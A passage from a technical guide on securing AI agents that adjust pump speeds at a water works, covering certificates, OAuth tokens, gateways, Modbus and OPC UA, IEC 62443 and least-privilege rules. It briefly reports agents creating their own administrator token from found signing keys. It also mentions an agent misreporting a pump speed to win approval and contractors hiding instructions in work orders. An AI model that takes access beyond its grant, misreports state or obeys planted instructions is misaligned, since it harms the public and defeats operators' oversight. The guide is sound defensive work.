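The Australian guidance recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services, "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS alone doesn't achieve this, because once the connection is open, both ends protect messages with shared keys, so a recording cannot prove to an outsider which end wrote a message. The guidance separately recommends signing commands, and a signed speed request would be much better evidence in an investigation.

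Mutual TLS also covers only one connection. If an agent's request reaches the gateway through an orchestrating program, the gateway receives the orchestrator's certificate, not the agent's, so the request has to carry the agent's identity in some other form.

### Short-lived tokens

An access token specifies what its holder may do and for how long. Under OAuth 2.0, the most widely used framework for this, an authorization server issues and signs the token, and the gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for that gateway. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, warns that people often leave keys and bearer tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who copies them can use them.

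A stolen proof-of-possession token is much less useful without the agent's private key. With each request, the agent must use that key to sign the type of request, its destination, the time and a number used only once.

Token exchange lets an engineer delegate authority to an agent without sharing a password. The engineer logs in and receives a token. The agent sends this token and its own credential to the authorization server, which checks both and issues a new token. The new token identifies the engineer in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. These fields don't determine how the server should combine the two parties' permissions.

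| Item | Who signs it | Who checks it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's certificate | Certificate authority | Gateway | This key belongs to the pump agent |
| Record of the TLS exchange | Agent and gateway, separately | The other side | Each holds its private key now |
| Access token | Authorization server | Gateway | What the agent may do, for whom and until when |
| Speed request | Agent | Gateway | The agent sent exactly this request |

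All of this depends on the secrecy of the keys that sign certificates and tokens. The OpenAI agents that created their own administrator token in July 2026 had found signing-key material in a server's storage. A plant can keep its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controlled the server could still request signatures from the module but could not copy the key.

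An agent's identity also has to be removed when the agent is retired. South distinguishes revocation, which cancels an agent's current credentials, from de-provisioning, which removes the identity and everything attached to it. When the water works retires the pump agent, it has to delete the registry entry, the SPIFFE registration, and any accounts or permissions in the historian and gateway. Otherwise someone could start a program under the old identity and get a new certificate. SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and delete staff accounts across many systems, could automate these deletions, but its extension for agents is still experimental. Cancelling an agent's access in an emergency requires faster methods.

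### What an audit record reveals

Suppose P-102 ran too slowly one night, and the gateway's log contains a request made at 02:10 to set it to 62%. How the agent logged in determines what an investigator can learn from the entry.

| Arrangement | Requester in the log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "plant-service" | Which of the programs using the account sent the request |
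| Borrowed human account | "engineer-17" | Whether the engineer or an agent sent it |
| Independent agent identity | "pump-agent" | Whether a person asked for the change, and who |
| Delegated authority | "pump-agent for engineer-17" | Whether the engineer wanted this particular change |

The borrowed account is the worst of the four because its record is misleading as well as incomplete. An engineer could be blamed for a command the agent sent, or could blame the agent for their own mistake. A shared account's record is less misleading because it doesn't name a person. With delegated authority, the investigator can check both the agent's activity log and the engineer's instructions, but the record shows only that the engineer authorized the agent, not that the engineer chose 62%.

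Few organisations seem to keep good records. According to survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed codes that any program can use to gain access. These figures cover businesses in general. Plants may well do worse, since control rooms have long used shared logins so that nobody has to enter a password during an alarm.

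An agent also needs its own operating-system account, preferably on a separate server. NIST points out that organisations find it hard to keep a central record of agents that run on employees' computers under the employees' accounts.

### When no engineer is logged in

A token that names both the engineer and the agent depends on a recent login, but the pumps have to run all night and the engineer is asleep at 02:10. The easy fixes, keeping the engineer's session open or issuing a token that lasts until morning, would make the log attribute eight hours of changes to someone who saw none of them. They would also give anyone who stole a bearer token all night to use it.

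South argues that long-running work needs a durable identity for the agent itself, separate from the person who started the task. South's example is an office agent that spends days or weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. The pump agent could likewise use its own identity for routine changes between 60% and 80%. Its token could also refer to a standing approval, with an end date, that the engineer signed in advance. The log entry would be "pump-agent, under approval 14 by engineer-17", which is accurate even if the engineer is asleep when the agent makes the change.

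Changes outside the agent's routine need a person's approval. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets an agent request approval from someone who isn't logged in. The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which sends a prompt to an engineer's phone. The prompt can describe the action, for instance "run P-101 and P-103 at 85% because P-102 has failed". If the engineer approves, the server issues the agent a token.

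Using CIBA to approve every change would not work. If the pump agent adjusted speeds every 10 minutes, the engineer would get 48 prompts in an eight-hour night. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, and attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents. The water works should therefore save prompts for rare events and decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The safest default is probably to leave the pumps at their current speeds and alert the control room.

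OAuth is designed for an agent that acts for one person, but a control-room agent may act for a whole shift team, whose members have different permissions. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents. At each handover, a plant could issue a new token that names the incoming shift leader.

### A sub-agent and a 15-minute token

An agent may start another agent to handle part of its task. The sub-agent should have its own identity and less authority than its parent, a principle known as scope attenuation. Its permissions should be the overlap between what the parent holds and what the subtask needs, and its token should expire no later than the parent's:

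sub-agent's expiry = the earlier of (parent's expiry) and (time of issue + requested lifetime)

At 14:00 the pump agent at the water works receives a 15-minute token for all three pumps. At 14:05 it starts a sub-agent to adjust P-102 and requests a five-minute token for it. That token expires at 14:10. If the pump agent had requested 15 minutes, the sub-agent's token would have expired at 14:15 instead of 14:20, because it cannot outlast the pump agent's own token.

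| | Pump agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | P-101, P-102, P-103 | P-102 |
| Token valid | 14:00 to 14:15 | 14:05 to 14:10 |
| Largest cut in speed, starting from 66.7% | 6.7 points on each pump, in two steps | 5 points on one pump |
| Largest cut in flow | 25 litres a second | 6.25 litres a second |

The last two rows assume that the gateway lacks the demand rule, which would block both cuts. The smaller figure is partly due to the token's short lifetime, because the rate limit allows 5 points in any 10 minutes and a five-minute token leaves time for only one step, worth 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 litres a second. The short lifetime limits the cut only if the gateway applies the rate limit to each pump. If it counted changes separately for each token, an agent could start several sub-agents and get a new allowance with each.

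Expiry blocks new requests but does not reverse changes already made. P-102 stays at the lower speed after 14:10, and the town loses 22,500 litres an hour (6.25 litres a second × 3,600 seconds) until someone corrects the speed.

The parent can pass on authority in two main ways. With token exchange, the parent requests a narrower token from the authorization server. The server can refuse, and it keeps a record, but each request takes time and needs a working connection. With newer token formats called macaroons and Biscuits, the parent can add restrictions to its own token without contacting a server, and the recipient can verify that nobody has removed them. These tokens are harder to cancel once an agent has passed them on. The pump agent changes speeds only every few minutes, so it can easily tolerate the delay of token exchange. South also suggests limiting the number of operations a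 token allows, so the sub-agent's token could permit a single speed change.

ASD's ACSC and its partners would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and they want delegations to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace the authority back to the original person. Servers also lack a common vocabulary for comparing permissions, so one server may be unable to tell whether another has narrowed them. The water works can define its own vocabulary because it runs both the gateway and the authorization server, but it loses that advantage when a supplier's agent calls agents from a third company.

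### Plants that lose their outside connection

A plant may lose its outside connection because a cable is cut, its provider has an outage, or staff disconnect it during an attack. If the authorization server and CA are in the cloud, the agent's credentials then expire one after another.

| Credential | Lifetime | Renewed every | Time left when the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 to 15 minutes |
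| Agent's certificate | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours |

The pump agent would stop within 15 minutes, even though the pumps, PLCs and gateway were all working. A longer-lived token, such as one valid for 24 hours, would keep the agent running through most short outages, but a thief could also use a stolen token for up to a day.

The alternative is to issue credentials locally. The company keeps its root CA, which every system trusts, offline at head office. The root CA signs a certificate for a second CA at the water works. This certificate is valid for perhaps a year and only for identities at that site. With a local authorization server and a local copy of the registry, the agent can renew all its credentials without an outside connection. However, the water works must then guard its own signing keys, and its copy of the registry may go out of date. If head office retires an agent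 while the connection is down, the site will continue to accept it until the connection returns, so local staff need to be able to delete registry entries themselves.

Some agents aren't worth this effort. If the pump agent only saves electricity, the water works could let the agent's credentials expire, leave the pumps at their last speeds and have an operator take over. The operator would need an immediate alarm, because if the pumps stayed at 66.7% while morning demand rose to 300 litres a second, the town would be 50 litres a second short.

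Credentials with expiry times also depend on accurate clocks. Suppose that the authorization server issues a token at 02:00 that expires at 02:15.

- If the gateway's clock is 20 minutes fast, it reads 02:20 when the token arrives. The gateway rejects the token as expired, and will reject every later one too.
- If the clock is 20 minutes slow, the gateway accepts the token until the real time is 02:35, so a 15-minute token lasts for 35 minutes. If the token also has a start time, the gateway rejects it until 02:20.

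Ordinary clock drift rarely makes a gateway reject a valid credential. A clock with an error of 50 parts per million gains or loses about 4.3 seconds a day (0.00005 × 86,400), so it takes two weeks to be a minute out, and gateways often tolerate a minute or so of difference. The greater danger is a storm that cuts both the power and the outside connection, because a clock with a dead battery may then reset to a date years ago. A time server inside the plant, with a satellite receiver and a battery, deals with both problems. The plant has to protect this server, because an attacker who can set the clocks back can make expired credentials work again.

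### NIST and IETF work on agent identity

TLS, X.509 certificates and OAuth are mature standards, but the rules for applying them to agents are still in draft. NIST (2026) published its concept paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. By mid-November NIST had released a summary of the comments but not a draft project description. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". It describes the project in terms of enterprises that want agents to take actions such as putting software into production, and does not mention industrial control.

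The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is a little further along. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and existing standards for workload identity (the identity of a running program) to agents. The IETF working group on workload identity has agreed to work on the draft and replaced it with its own version, which may still change a good deal. Otsuka and colleagues noted that the security section of an early version read only "TODO Security". *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate draft from Huawei, discusses independent identities for agents within the same family of standards.

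A plant owner buying a system now can reasonably require mutual TLS, short-lived certificates and OAuth tokens, but it is too early to require compliance with an agent-identity standard.

### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Kasselman and colleagues set out to use existing standards "rather than defining new protocols". NIST similarly argues in its post that most failings in agent deployments are old ones, such as shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive access, and that existing identity standards are the foundation for fixing them. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, OAuth and the newer workload standards together in production. This shows that the combination can work in a software company, but not that it would work in a plant with 20-year-old controllers.

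Otsuka and colleagues themselves disagree with this view. They argue that agents differ from people and ordinary programs because the same input can produce different actions, anyone with the files can copy an agent, and many agents keep no memory between sessions. They conclude that agents need an identity system designed from first principles. Kurtz and Krawiecka also call traditional access systems, designed mainly for people, structurally inadequate for agents.

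Copying is the easiest of these problems to solve with existing methods. A copy of the pump agent without its private key cannot connect as the pump agent, and a plant can store the key in a chip that doesn't release it. The agent's lack of memory also matters little, because the registry and certificate persist.

Unpredictable behaviour is a real problem, but a new identity system would not obviously help, just as an engineer's badge doesn't show what the engineer will do. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that none of the newer credentials they review can show whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. Limiting what an agent can request addresses this risk more directly.

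The case for new identity standards is much stronger when agents cross company boundaries. South points out that SPIFFE relies on control of the infrastructure where the software runs. The water works can inspect a program on its own server, but not one in a pump supplier's cloud. If the supplier's agent runs there, its certificate shows only that the supplier vouches for it. Until better standards exist, the water works could require the supplier to run the agent on a server at the plant, or give it read-only access.

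## Connecting agents to equipment that cannot check who is calling

The pump agent's certificate and tokens get its request as far as the gateway, but the PLC beyond the gateway may be unable to read either. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA and other US agencies. A PLC on such a network acts on almost any correctly formed command. The plant therefore has to check the caller before the command reaches the PLC, and close the other routes to the PLC.

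### What a Modbus controller receives

Modbus, which dates from 1979, is one of the most common industrial protocols. Suppose the gateway at the water works has approved a request to run P-102 at 65%. The PLC stores that pump's setpoint in register 2, a numbered slot in its memory, in tenths of a per cent. The gateway sends it 12 bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

| Field | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
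| Transaction identifier | 00 07 | Matches the reply to the request |
| Protocol identifier | 00 00 | Modbus |
| Length | 00 06 | Six more bytes follow |
| Unit identifier | 01 | Which device should act |
| Function code | 06 | Write one register |
| Register address | 00 02 | Speed setpoint of P-102 |
| Value | 02 8A | 650, meaning 65.0% |

No field identifies the sender, and nothing proves that the message is genuine or recent. An intruder on the same network could send these bytes with the last two changed to 00 00, which would set the pump's speed to 0%. Some PLCs accept commands only from listed network addresses, but an intruder's machine can often take over a listed address.

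The PLC can return an error if it doesn't support the function or has no such register. Modbus has no error for a dangerous value, because the protocol doesn't define what a register's value means. Any limit on pump speed has to be enforced by the PLC's program or by something placed in front of it.

A secured version, Modbus/TCP Security, carries the same message inside a mutual TLS connection. The caller's certificate can include a role, which the PLC uses to decide whether to allow the write. Other industrial protocols have secured versions too, but CISA reports that plants often leave these features off to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older equipment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says many industrial systems are decades old and cannot support TLS. FedScoop's *How agencies can secure OT without shutting it down* also cites a fragmented supplier market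 and the operational risk of updates. If a plant switches one PLC to TLS, every screen and historian that communicates with it must support TLS too.

Certificates can also expire while a pump is running. CISA's guide treats signing as generally safer than full encryption because an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages remain readable. This is true only if the PLC still acts on messages whose signatures it cannot validate, which an attacker could exploit to send a forged command. The plant would have to weigh that risk against the risk that the PLC rejects a genuine command.

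### How OPC UA identifies a caller

OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) is a newer protocol with security built in. A connection with its protections switched on works like this:

1. The calling program and the server exchange application certificates, and each checks that it trusts the other's.
2. They open a secure channel, in which they sign every message and can also encrypt it.
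3. The caller starts a session and presents a user token. This can be a name and password, a certificate, or a token from an outside authorization server.
4. The server assigns the session one or more roles. The specification defines several, including Observer for reading data, Operator for also writing some live values, and Engineer for changing configuration. The owner can set permissions for each role on each variable.

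Separate identities for the program and the user suit an agent because the application certificate can identify the pump agent, while the user token identifies the engineer it is acting for. The specification also allows a server to restrict a role to particular applications, so the owner could give engineer-17 the Engineer role at the engineering workstation but withhold it when the same engineer's token arrives through an agent. The owner has to set this up, because OPC UA has no general rule for combining an engineer's permissions with an agent's.

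| | Modbus | Modbus/TCP Security | OPC UA, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the calling program | None | Certificate | Application certificate |
| Separate proof of the user | None | None | User token |
| Permissions | None | Role in the certificate | Roles, with permissions on each variable |
| Protection against altered messages | None | TLS | Signatures |

An OPC UA server can also offer an unsecured mode and accept anonymous users. A plant that enables both gains little security over Modbus. "Supports OPC UA" on a data sheet may refer to a server on a supervisory computer that translates each request into Modbus for an old PLC. In that case, the identity checks end at the supervisory computer.

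### One request from agent to pump

At the water works, the request to run P-102 at 65% passes through the gateway in five steps.

1. The agent connects by mutual TLS and sends its token with a signed speed request. The gateway checks the certificate, the token and the signature.
2. The gateway applies its permission rules, such as the range of 60% to 80%.
3. It records the agent, the approval, the old speed and the new one.
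4. It opens its own connection to the PLC and sends the 12 bytes. The agent's identity goes no further.
5. The PLC repeats the message back as confirmation. The gateway then reads the register, records the result and replies to the agent.

If the PLC keeps a log, it can show only that a command came from the gateway's address. The gateway's record is the only link between the agent and the pump, so an investigator has to match it with the PLC's entry by time, register and value.

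The PLC cannot distinguish the gateway's message from a copy sent by another machine, so a firewall in front of the PLC has to block Modbus traffic from everywhere except the gateway. The operators' SCADA server needs a separate permitted route so that they can control the pumps if the gateway fails. No agent should run on that server or have an account there. Where a PLC cannot use a secured protocol, CISA recommends sending the old protocol through a secure tunnel, for instance with a TLS gateway. The cable between the tunnel and the PLC remains unprotected, so it should be short and preferably inside the same locked cabinet as the PLC.

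### Ways around the gateway, and what happens when it fails

A gateway cannot stop a command that takes another route. A pump supplier may have installed a mobile modem for maintenance, or a contractor's laptop may still be plugged into the PLC's network. Attackers look for exposed controllers. In July 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting PLCs across US critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an August advisory about AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that attackers used for reconnaissance against Siemens S7 controllers. A persistent agent inside the plant could find the same exposed controllers.

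CISA warns that actively scanning a network can knock an old device offline, so the water works could instead look for these routes by comparing its firewall rules with a recording of normal traffic. During planned maintenance, an engineer could also check that a single harmless read from the agent's server to the PLC fails.

If the gateway logs in to every OPC UA server as an administrator, a mistake in its rules gives every agent administrator access. The owner should give the gateway separate accounts for reading and writing, with write access only to the three pump setpoints. Modbus has no accounts, so a filter between the gateway and the PLC has to inspect the messages. The filter could block all writes except function code 06 messages that set the three setpoint registers to values from 600 to 800. A compromised gateway would then be unable to stop a pump. CISA similarly describes setting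 read and write permissions for individual data points within a PLC.

Agents also don't need to see the gateway's passwords. Help Net Security's *AppGate gives OT supervisors live monitoring and session termination controls* (2026) describes a product that keeps credentials in a vault and inserts them when a contractor's session starts, so the contractor never holds them. An agent behind such a system could not leak a PLC password, whatever an attacker asked it to do. This description comes from the vendor. The vault also becomes an attractive target.

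When the gateway stops working, it can either refuse all requests or let them through unchecked. Refusal is right for the pump agent because the PLCs keep the pumps at their last setpoints and operators can still use SCADA. But refusing requests can leave a job half done. Suppose the agent is raising all three pumps from 66.7% to 80% to meet an expected morning peak of 300 litres a second. If the gateway fails after the first step, the pumps stay at 71.7% and deliver 3 × 1.25 × 71.7 ≈ 269 litres a second, which is 31 less than the town needs at the peak. The control room therefore needs an immediate alarm, as it does when the agent's credentials expire.

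A failure between the command and the reply is harder to handle, because the gateway cannot determine whether the PLC acted. Requests should state the final speed, as in "set P-102 to 65%", so that repeating them is harmless. A repeated "lower P-102 by 5 points" could lower the speed twice.

Refusing every request would be dangerous for people in an emergency. The AppGate product blocks a session if it cannot start recording it, which suits a contractor's routine visit but could keep an operator out when a tank is overflowing. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests strictly audited "break-glass" accounts with limited lifespans, which staff use only in emergencies. An agent should never have credentials for these accounts.

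How much a gateway's delay matters depends on where the gateway sits. Two seconds of checks hardly matter when an agent changes a speed every 10 minutes, but they would delay a control loop that runs 10 times a second by 20 cycles. The gateway should therefore handle setpoints and leave the loop entirely within the PLC. It should also discard requests that have waited too long, since a speed that suited demand at 07:00 may be wrong by 07:20.

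In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, an identity software company, advises running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first and tightening the rules gradually. Monitoring first would reveal delays and mistaken refusals without interrupting the plant. But a gateway that only monitors doesn't enforce the pump agent's limits, so the agent should have no write access until the owner turns enforcement on.

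### Data out, questions in, commands in

Many agents never need to send a command to a PLC. Three kinds of connection give an agent progressively more access to the plant:

| | Data pushed out | Brokered read path | Brokered command path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transfer | The plant | The agent, through the gateway | The agent, through the gateway |
| What enters the plant network | Nothing, with a one-way device | Queries | Queries and new setpoints |
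| What a hijacked agent can do | Give bad advice, leak the copied data | Also read or overload live systems | Also send any command the gateway permits |
| Suitable work | Drafting work orders, forecasting maintenance | Investigating a fault as it develops | Adjusting pump speeds |

The plant can enforce the first arrangement with a data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light transmitter on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side, so even an attacker with full control of the outside computer cannot send a signal back through it. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections is weaker, because replies still come in and a change to its settings could let in more traffic.

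With one-way transfer, the receiver cannot acknowledge data or request a missing piece, so the sender usually numbers its messages and repeats some of them. The receiver can then detect missing messages but may be unable to recover them. This is tolerable for the agent that drafts work orders, which could use a copy of the historian that is a few minutes out of date.

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners encourage designs that push data out to AI systems "without persistent access into the OT network". Anyone who takes over the AI system or its supplier can use a standing inbound connection, even when the agent is idle. The agencies also warn that AI can add attack paths exposed to the internet, and that a supplier may not disclose every external connection its product makes. Pushing data out removes the inbound route, so the plant no longer has to trust the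 supplier to guard it. The plant still has to decide what to send, and the agencies advise protecting network diagrams and control logic in particular because they stay useful to an attacker for years.

Despite this preference, the guidance does not ban control by AI. It advises owners to keep a human in the loop, to route any new remote connection through their existing protected entry points, and to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

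Anything sent inward is much harder to secure. Smart Industry's *Taking a manageable approach to zero trust for operational technology* points out that a diode easily protects data leaving an old device, but zero trust requires multifactor authentication for commands going in, and old devices predate multifactor authentication. A diode also blocks inward traffic only on its own connection. At the water works, the drafting agent could work outside the plant, using data pushed out to it, while the pump agent runs on a server inside. If the work orders then return to the pump agent through another connection, they can carry a contractor's hidden instruction. The owner could reduce this risk by passing maintenance restrictions inward as fixed fields (pump, maximum speed, end date), with no free text.

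### What IEC 62443 requires

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for industrial control system security. Under Part 3-2, owners divide a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the controlled connections between zones). At the water works, the PLCs would form one zone and the agents' servers another, with the gateway in the conduit between them.

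Part 3-3 sets technical requirements for the whole system at four security levels. Level 1 addresses casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 addresses skilled attackers with extensive resources. These requirements from the 2013 edition bear most directly on agents:

| Requirement | What the system must be able to do | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| SR 1.2 | Authenticate software processes and devices from level 2, and identify each one uniquely from level 3 | The gateway checks the agent's own certificate |
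| SR 2.1, enhancement 1 | Enforce permissions for software and devices as well as people, from level 2 | The gateway applies the agent's limits |
| SR 5.1 | Separate control networks from other networks, from level 1 | The PLCs have their own network segment |
| SR 5.2 | Control traffic at zone boundaries from level 1, refuse it by default from level 2, and block it if the boundary protection fails from level 3 | The firewall admits only listed routes |

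SR 1.2 doesn't apply at level 1, so a plant at that level could connect an agent with no identity of its own. At level 2, several agents could share an identity. An owner who wants a separate record for each agent has to aim for level 3 on this requirement or require separate records in the contract. Part 4-2 has matching requirements for individual products, which a buyer can cite when ordering a PLC or gateway. The standards also allow compensating measures, so an old Modbus PLC can remain in a zone if something around it provides the missing protection.

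These standards treat an agent as an ordinary software process. They cover its certificate and permissions, but not an engineer delegating authority to it or a supplier replacing the AI model behind an unchanged certificate. SR 3.5 requires the system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect control. A gateway can do this for a pump speed by checking that the number is within a range, but it has no comparable test for whether a maintenance note contains an instruction meant to mislead an LLM.

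Owners can follow both IEC 62443 and zero trust. *Zero Trust in OT*, by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, refers to an August 2024 paper by the International Society of Automation that maps the standards to zero-trust outcomes.

### What zero-trust guidance asks of old equipment

Zero trust as used in offices would require every device to verify every request. CISA and the other US departments reject applying it wholesale to OT as "neither reasonable nor feasible". They ask very little of an old controller itself and put the checks in front of it. For remote access, they strongly recommend a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in and requires multifactor authentication. They also want data encrypted when it enters or leaves the control network, especially if it crosses a telecom company's lines. Where a plant has no secure protocol, they suggest monitoring the timing of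 messages, because a device that starts sending too often may be an impostor.

Some of this advice needs adjusting for an agent. An unattended agent cannot enter a code from a phone, and giving it the code generator would remove the separate check that the code is meant to provide. A private key stored in a chip is a better substitute. The advice against connecting IT and OT identity systems directly still applies. The pump agent should get its identity from the water works' own certificate authority, so that an intruder who takes over the office directory cannot create a pump agent.

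The NSA's October 2026 advice on zero trust in OT also applies to people who protect critical infrastructure outside the defence sector. MeriTalk reports that the announcement set no deadline and that the NSA, too, accepts that old and mission-specific equipment may not support the controls used in office IT. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces.

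MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's more detailed guidance, from November 2025, lists 105 zero-trust activities and outcomes for OT, 84 at the minimum target level and 21 at an advanced level. According to a FedScoop commentary, the Pentagon's strategy extends into OT only up to a defined line, and attackers will look for the point where enforcement ends. At the water works, enforcement ends at the cable between the gateway and the PLC.

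Only new equipment can move the check on callers closer to the pump. CISA's guide recommends using procurement to phase out insecure controllers, since newer ones can support secure protocols, access management and security logging. A PLC bought now may still be running in the 2040s, and it may arrive with its security features switched off. Before accepting the PLC, the water works should have the supplier demonstrate that the device refuses a write from a caller without a valid certificate.

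## Setting least-privilege permissions for each agent

A gateway can enforce an agent's limits only after somebody has decided what they should be. The usual starting point is a principle from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and it limits the damage from a hijacked agent in the same way.

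Few organisations come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Agents add to the problem because owners often give an agent one broad set of permissions to cover every task it might receive. In an example from the same paper, a coding agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository. A common type of access token for the code-hosting site GitHub gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

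### The intersection rule

When an agent at the water works acts for an engineer, three sets of permissions matter: what the engineer may do, what the agent's role allows and what the current task needs. The agent should have only the permissions that appear in all three:

effective permission = engineer's rights ∩ agent's role ∩ current task

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose engineer-17 asks the pump agent to carry out a work order on P-102.

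| | Pumps | Speeds | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-17 | All three | 0% to 100% | Read all histories, rewrite PLC programs |
| Pump agent's role | All three | 60% to 80%, changing by at most 5 points in 10 minutes | Read pump histories |
| Work order | P-102 | No extra limit | Read P-102's history |
| Overlap | P-102 | 60% to 80%, changing by at most 5 points in 10 minutes | Read P-102's history |

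*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes access this way. A delegation token names an engineer and an agent, and the rule determines how to combine their permissions.

The rule also prevents people from using an agent to exceed their own rights. If a trainee with read-only access asks the pump agent to slow P-102, the overlap contains no permission to change speeds, so the gateway refuses. The rule doesn't stop a contractor's hidden instruction, because the agent that reads it is acting for the engineer and has the engineer's rights.

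A missing entry has to mean "no access". If the gateway treated a work order with no pump number as covering every pump, a clerical error would widen the agent's permissions. Malik and colleagues describe a system that refuses anything its policies don't mention. It also requires the person who delegated the task to have an active session, which the researchers acknowledge causes problems after hours. At the water works, the pump agent's standing approval would cover work at night.

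### Five checks on one request

The gateway applies the rule to each request through a series of checks:

1. **Identity.** The agent's certificate and token are valid, and the registry lists the agent.
2. **Tool.** The agent may use the pump-speed tool but not the PLC programming tool.
3. **Function.** Within the pump-speed tool, it may read a speed or request a new one but not stop a pump.
4. **Parameter value.** The pump is the one in the work order, the new speed is between 60% and 80%, and the change respects the rate limit.
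5. **Context.** The work order is open, the time is within its window, and no operator has taken manual control of the pump.

A request must pass every check, so the order of the checks doesn't affect whether it succeeds. The order does affect which reason for refusal goes into the log, and running the simple checks first means the gateway doesn't read the pump's state for a request that fails one of them.

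Suppose P-102 is running at 78% and has not changed speed in the past 10 minutes. The agent sends three alternative requests, all of which pass the identity, tool and function checks.

| Requested speed | Within 60% to 80%? | Change from 78% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | No | Up 6 points | Refused on range |
| 70% | Yes | Down 8 points | Refused on rate of change |
| 74% | Yes | Down 4 points | Passes, if the context check also succeeds |

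The request for 84% would also have failed the rate-of-change check. The agent can still reach 70% by requesting 74% and then, 10 minutes later, 70%.

Parameter limits are easy to get wrong. The gateway has to read the pump's current speed from the PLC, because an agent that reported 74% instead of 78% could get a change to 70% approved in one step. The gateway also has to calculate the size of the change. Malik and colleagues check parameters with text patterns, which they admit cannot express every constraint. A pattern can accept whole numbers from 60 to 80, but it cannot compare 70 with the pump's current speed.

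A permission rule can limit a parameter only if it names that parameter correctly. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an LLM writes the permission rules. In one case the LLM got a parameter's name wrong, so the real parameter had no limit. Checking each rule against the tool's list of parameters would catch this mistake.

Limits can also get lost when software translates a request. P-102's register holds tenths of a per cent, so the gateway has to write 740 for 74%. Writing 74 would set the pump to 7.4%, even if the request had passed every check. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an office example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the credential gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail server can validate that credential correctly and still deliver anything to anyone.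 Zhou and Zhang's test is that the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. At the water works, the filter in front of the PLC would stop the mistaken 74 because it is below the filter's minimum of 600.

### Permitted changes that add up to a shortage

Suppose the gateway approves 74% for P-102 at 14:00, while P-101 and P-103 are both at 65%. The agent has a separate work order for each pump, to reduce wear by running it as slowly as permitted. It makes a separate series of changes for each work order.

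| Time | P-101 | P-102 | P-103 | Total flow (litres a second) | Against demand of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 65% | 74% | 65% | 255 | 5 over |
| 14:10 | 60% | 69% | 60% | 236.25 | 13.75 short |
| 14:20 | 60% | 64% | 60% | 230 | 20 short |
| 14:30 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 225 | 25 short |

Every change stays within the range and the rate limit, and each applies to the pump in its work order. The town is short of water because no check covers the three pumps together. The demand rule would add that check by requiring the three speeds to total at least 200. At 14:00 they total 204, so the agent could cut only 4 points across all three pumps, and the gateway would refuse the first 5-point cut.

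The constraint can still fail if requests arrive together. Suppose three sub-agents, one for each pump, each request a 3-point cut at 14:10. Each cut on its own would leave a total of 201. If the gateway checks all three requests against the same readings before carrying any out, it approves them all, and the total falls to 195 and the flow to 243.75 litres a second.

Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two purchasing agents. Each may buy one item, and together they buy two for a task that needed only one. They solve it with a shared reservation. The gateway checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first request to arrive reserves 3 of the 4 points, and the gateway refuses the other two requests. If the connection to the PLC then times out, the gateway should keep the reservation until it has read the register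 and confirmed whether the speed changed. It must also reread all three speeds before each check, because operators can change them through SCADA.

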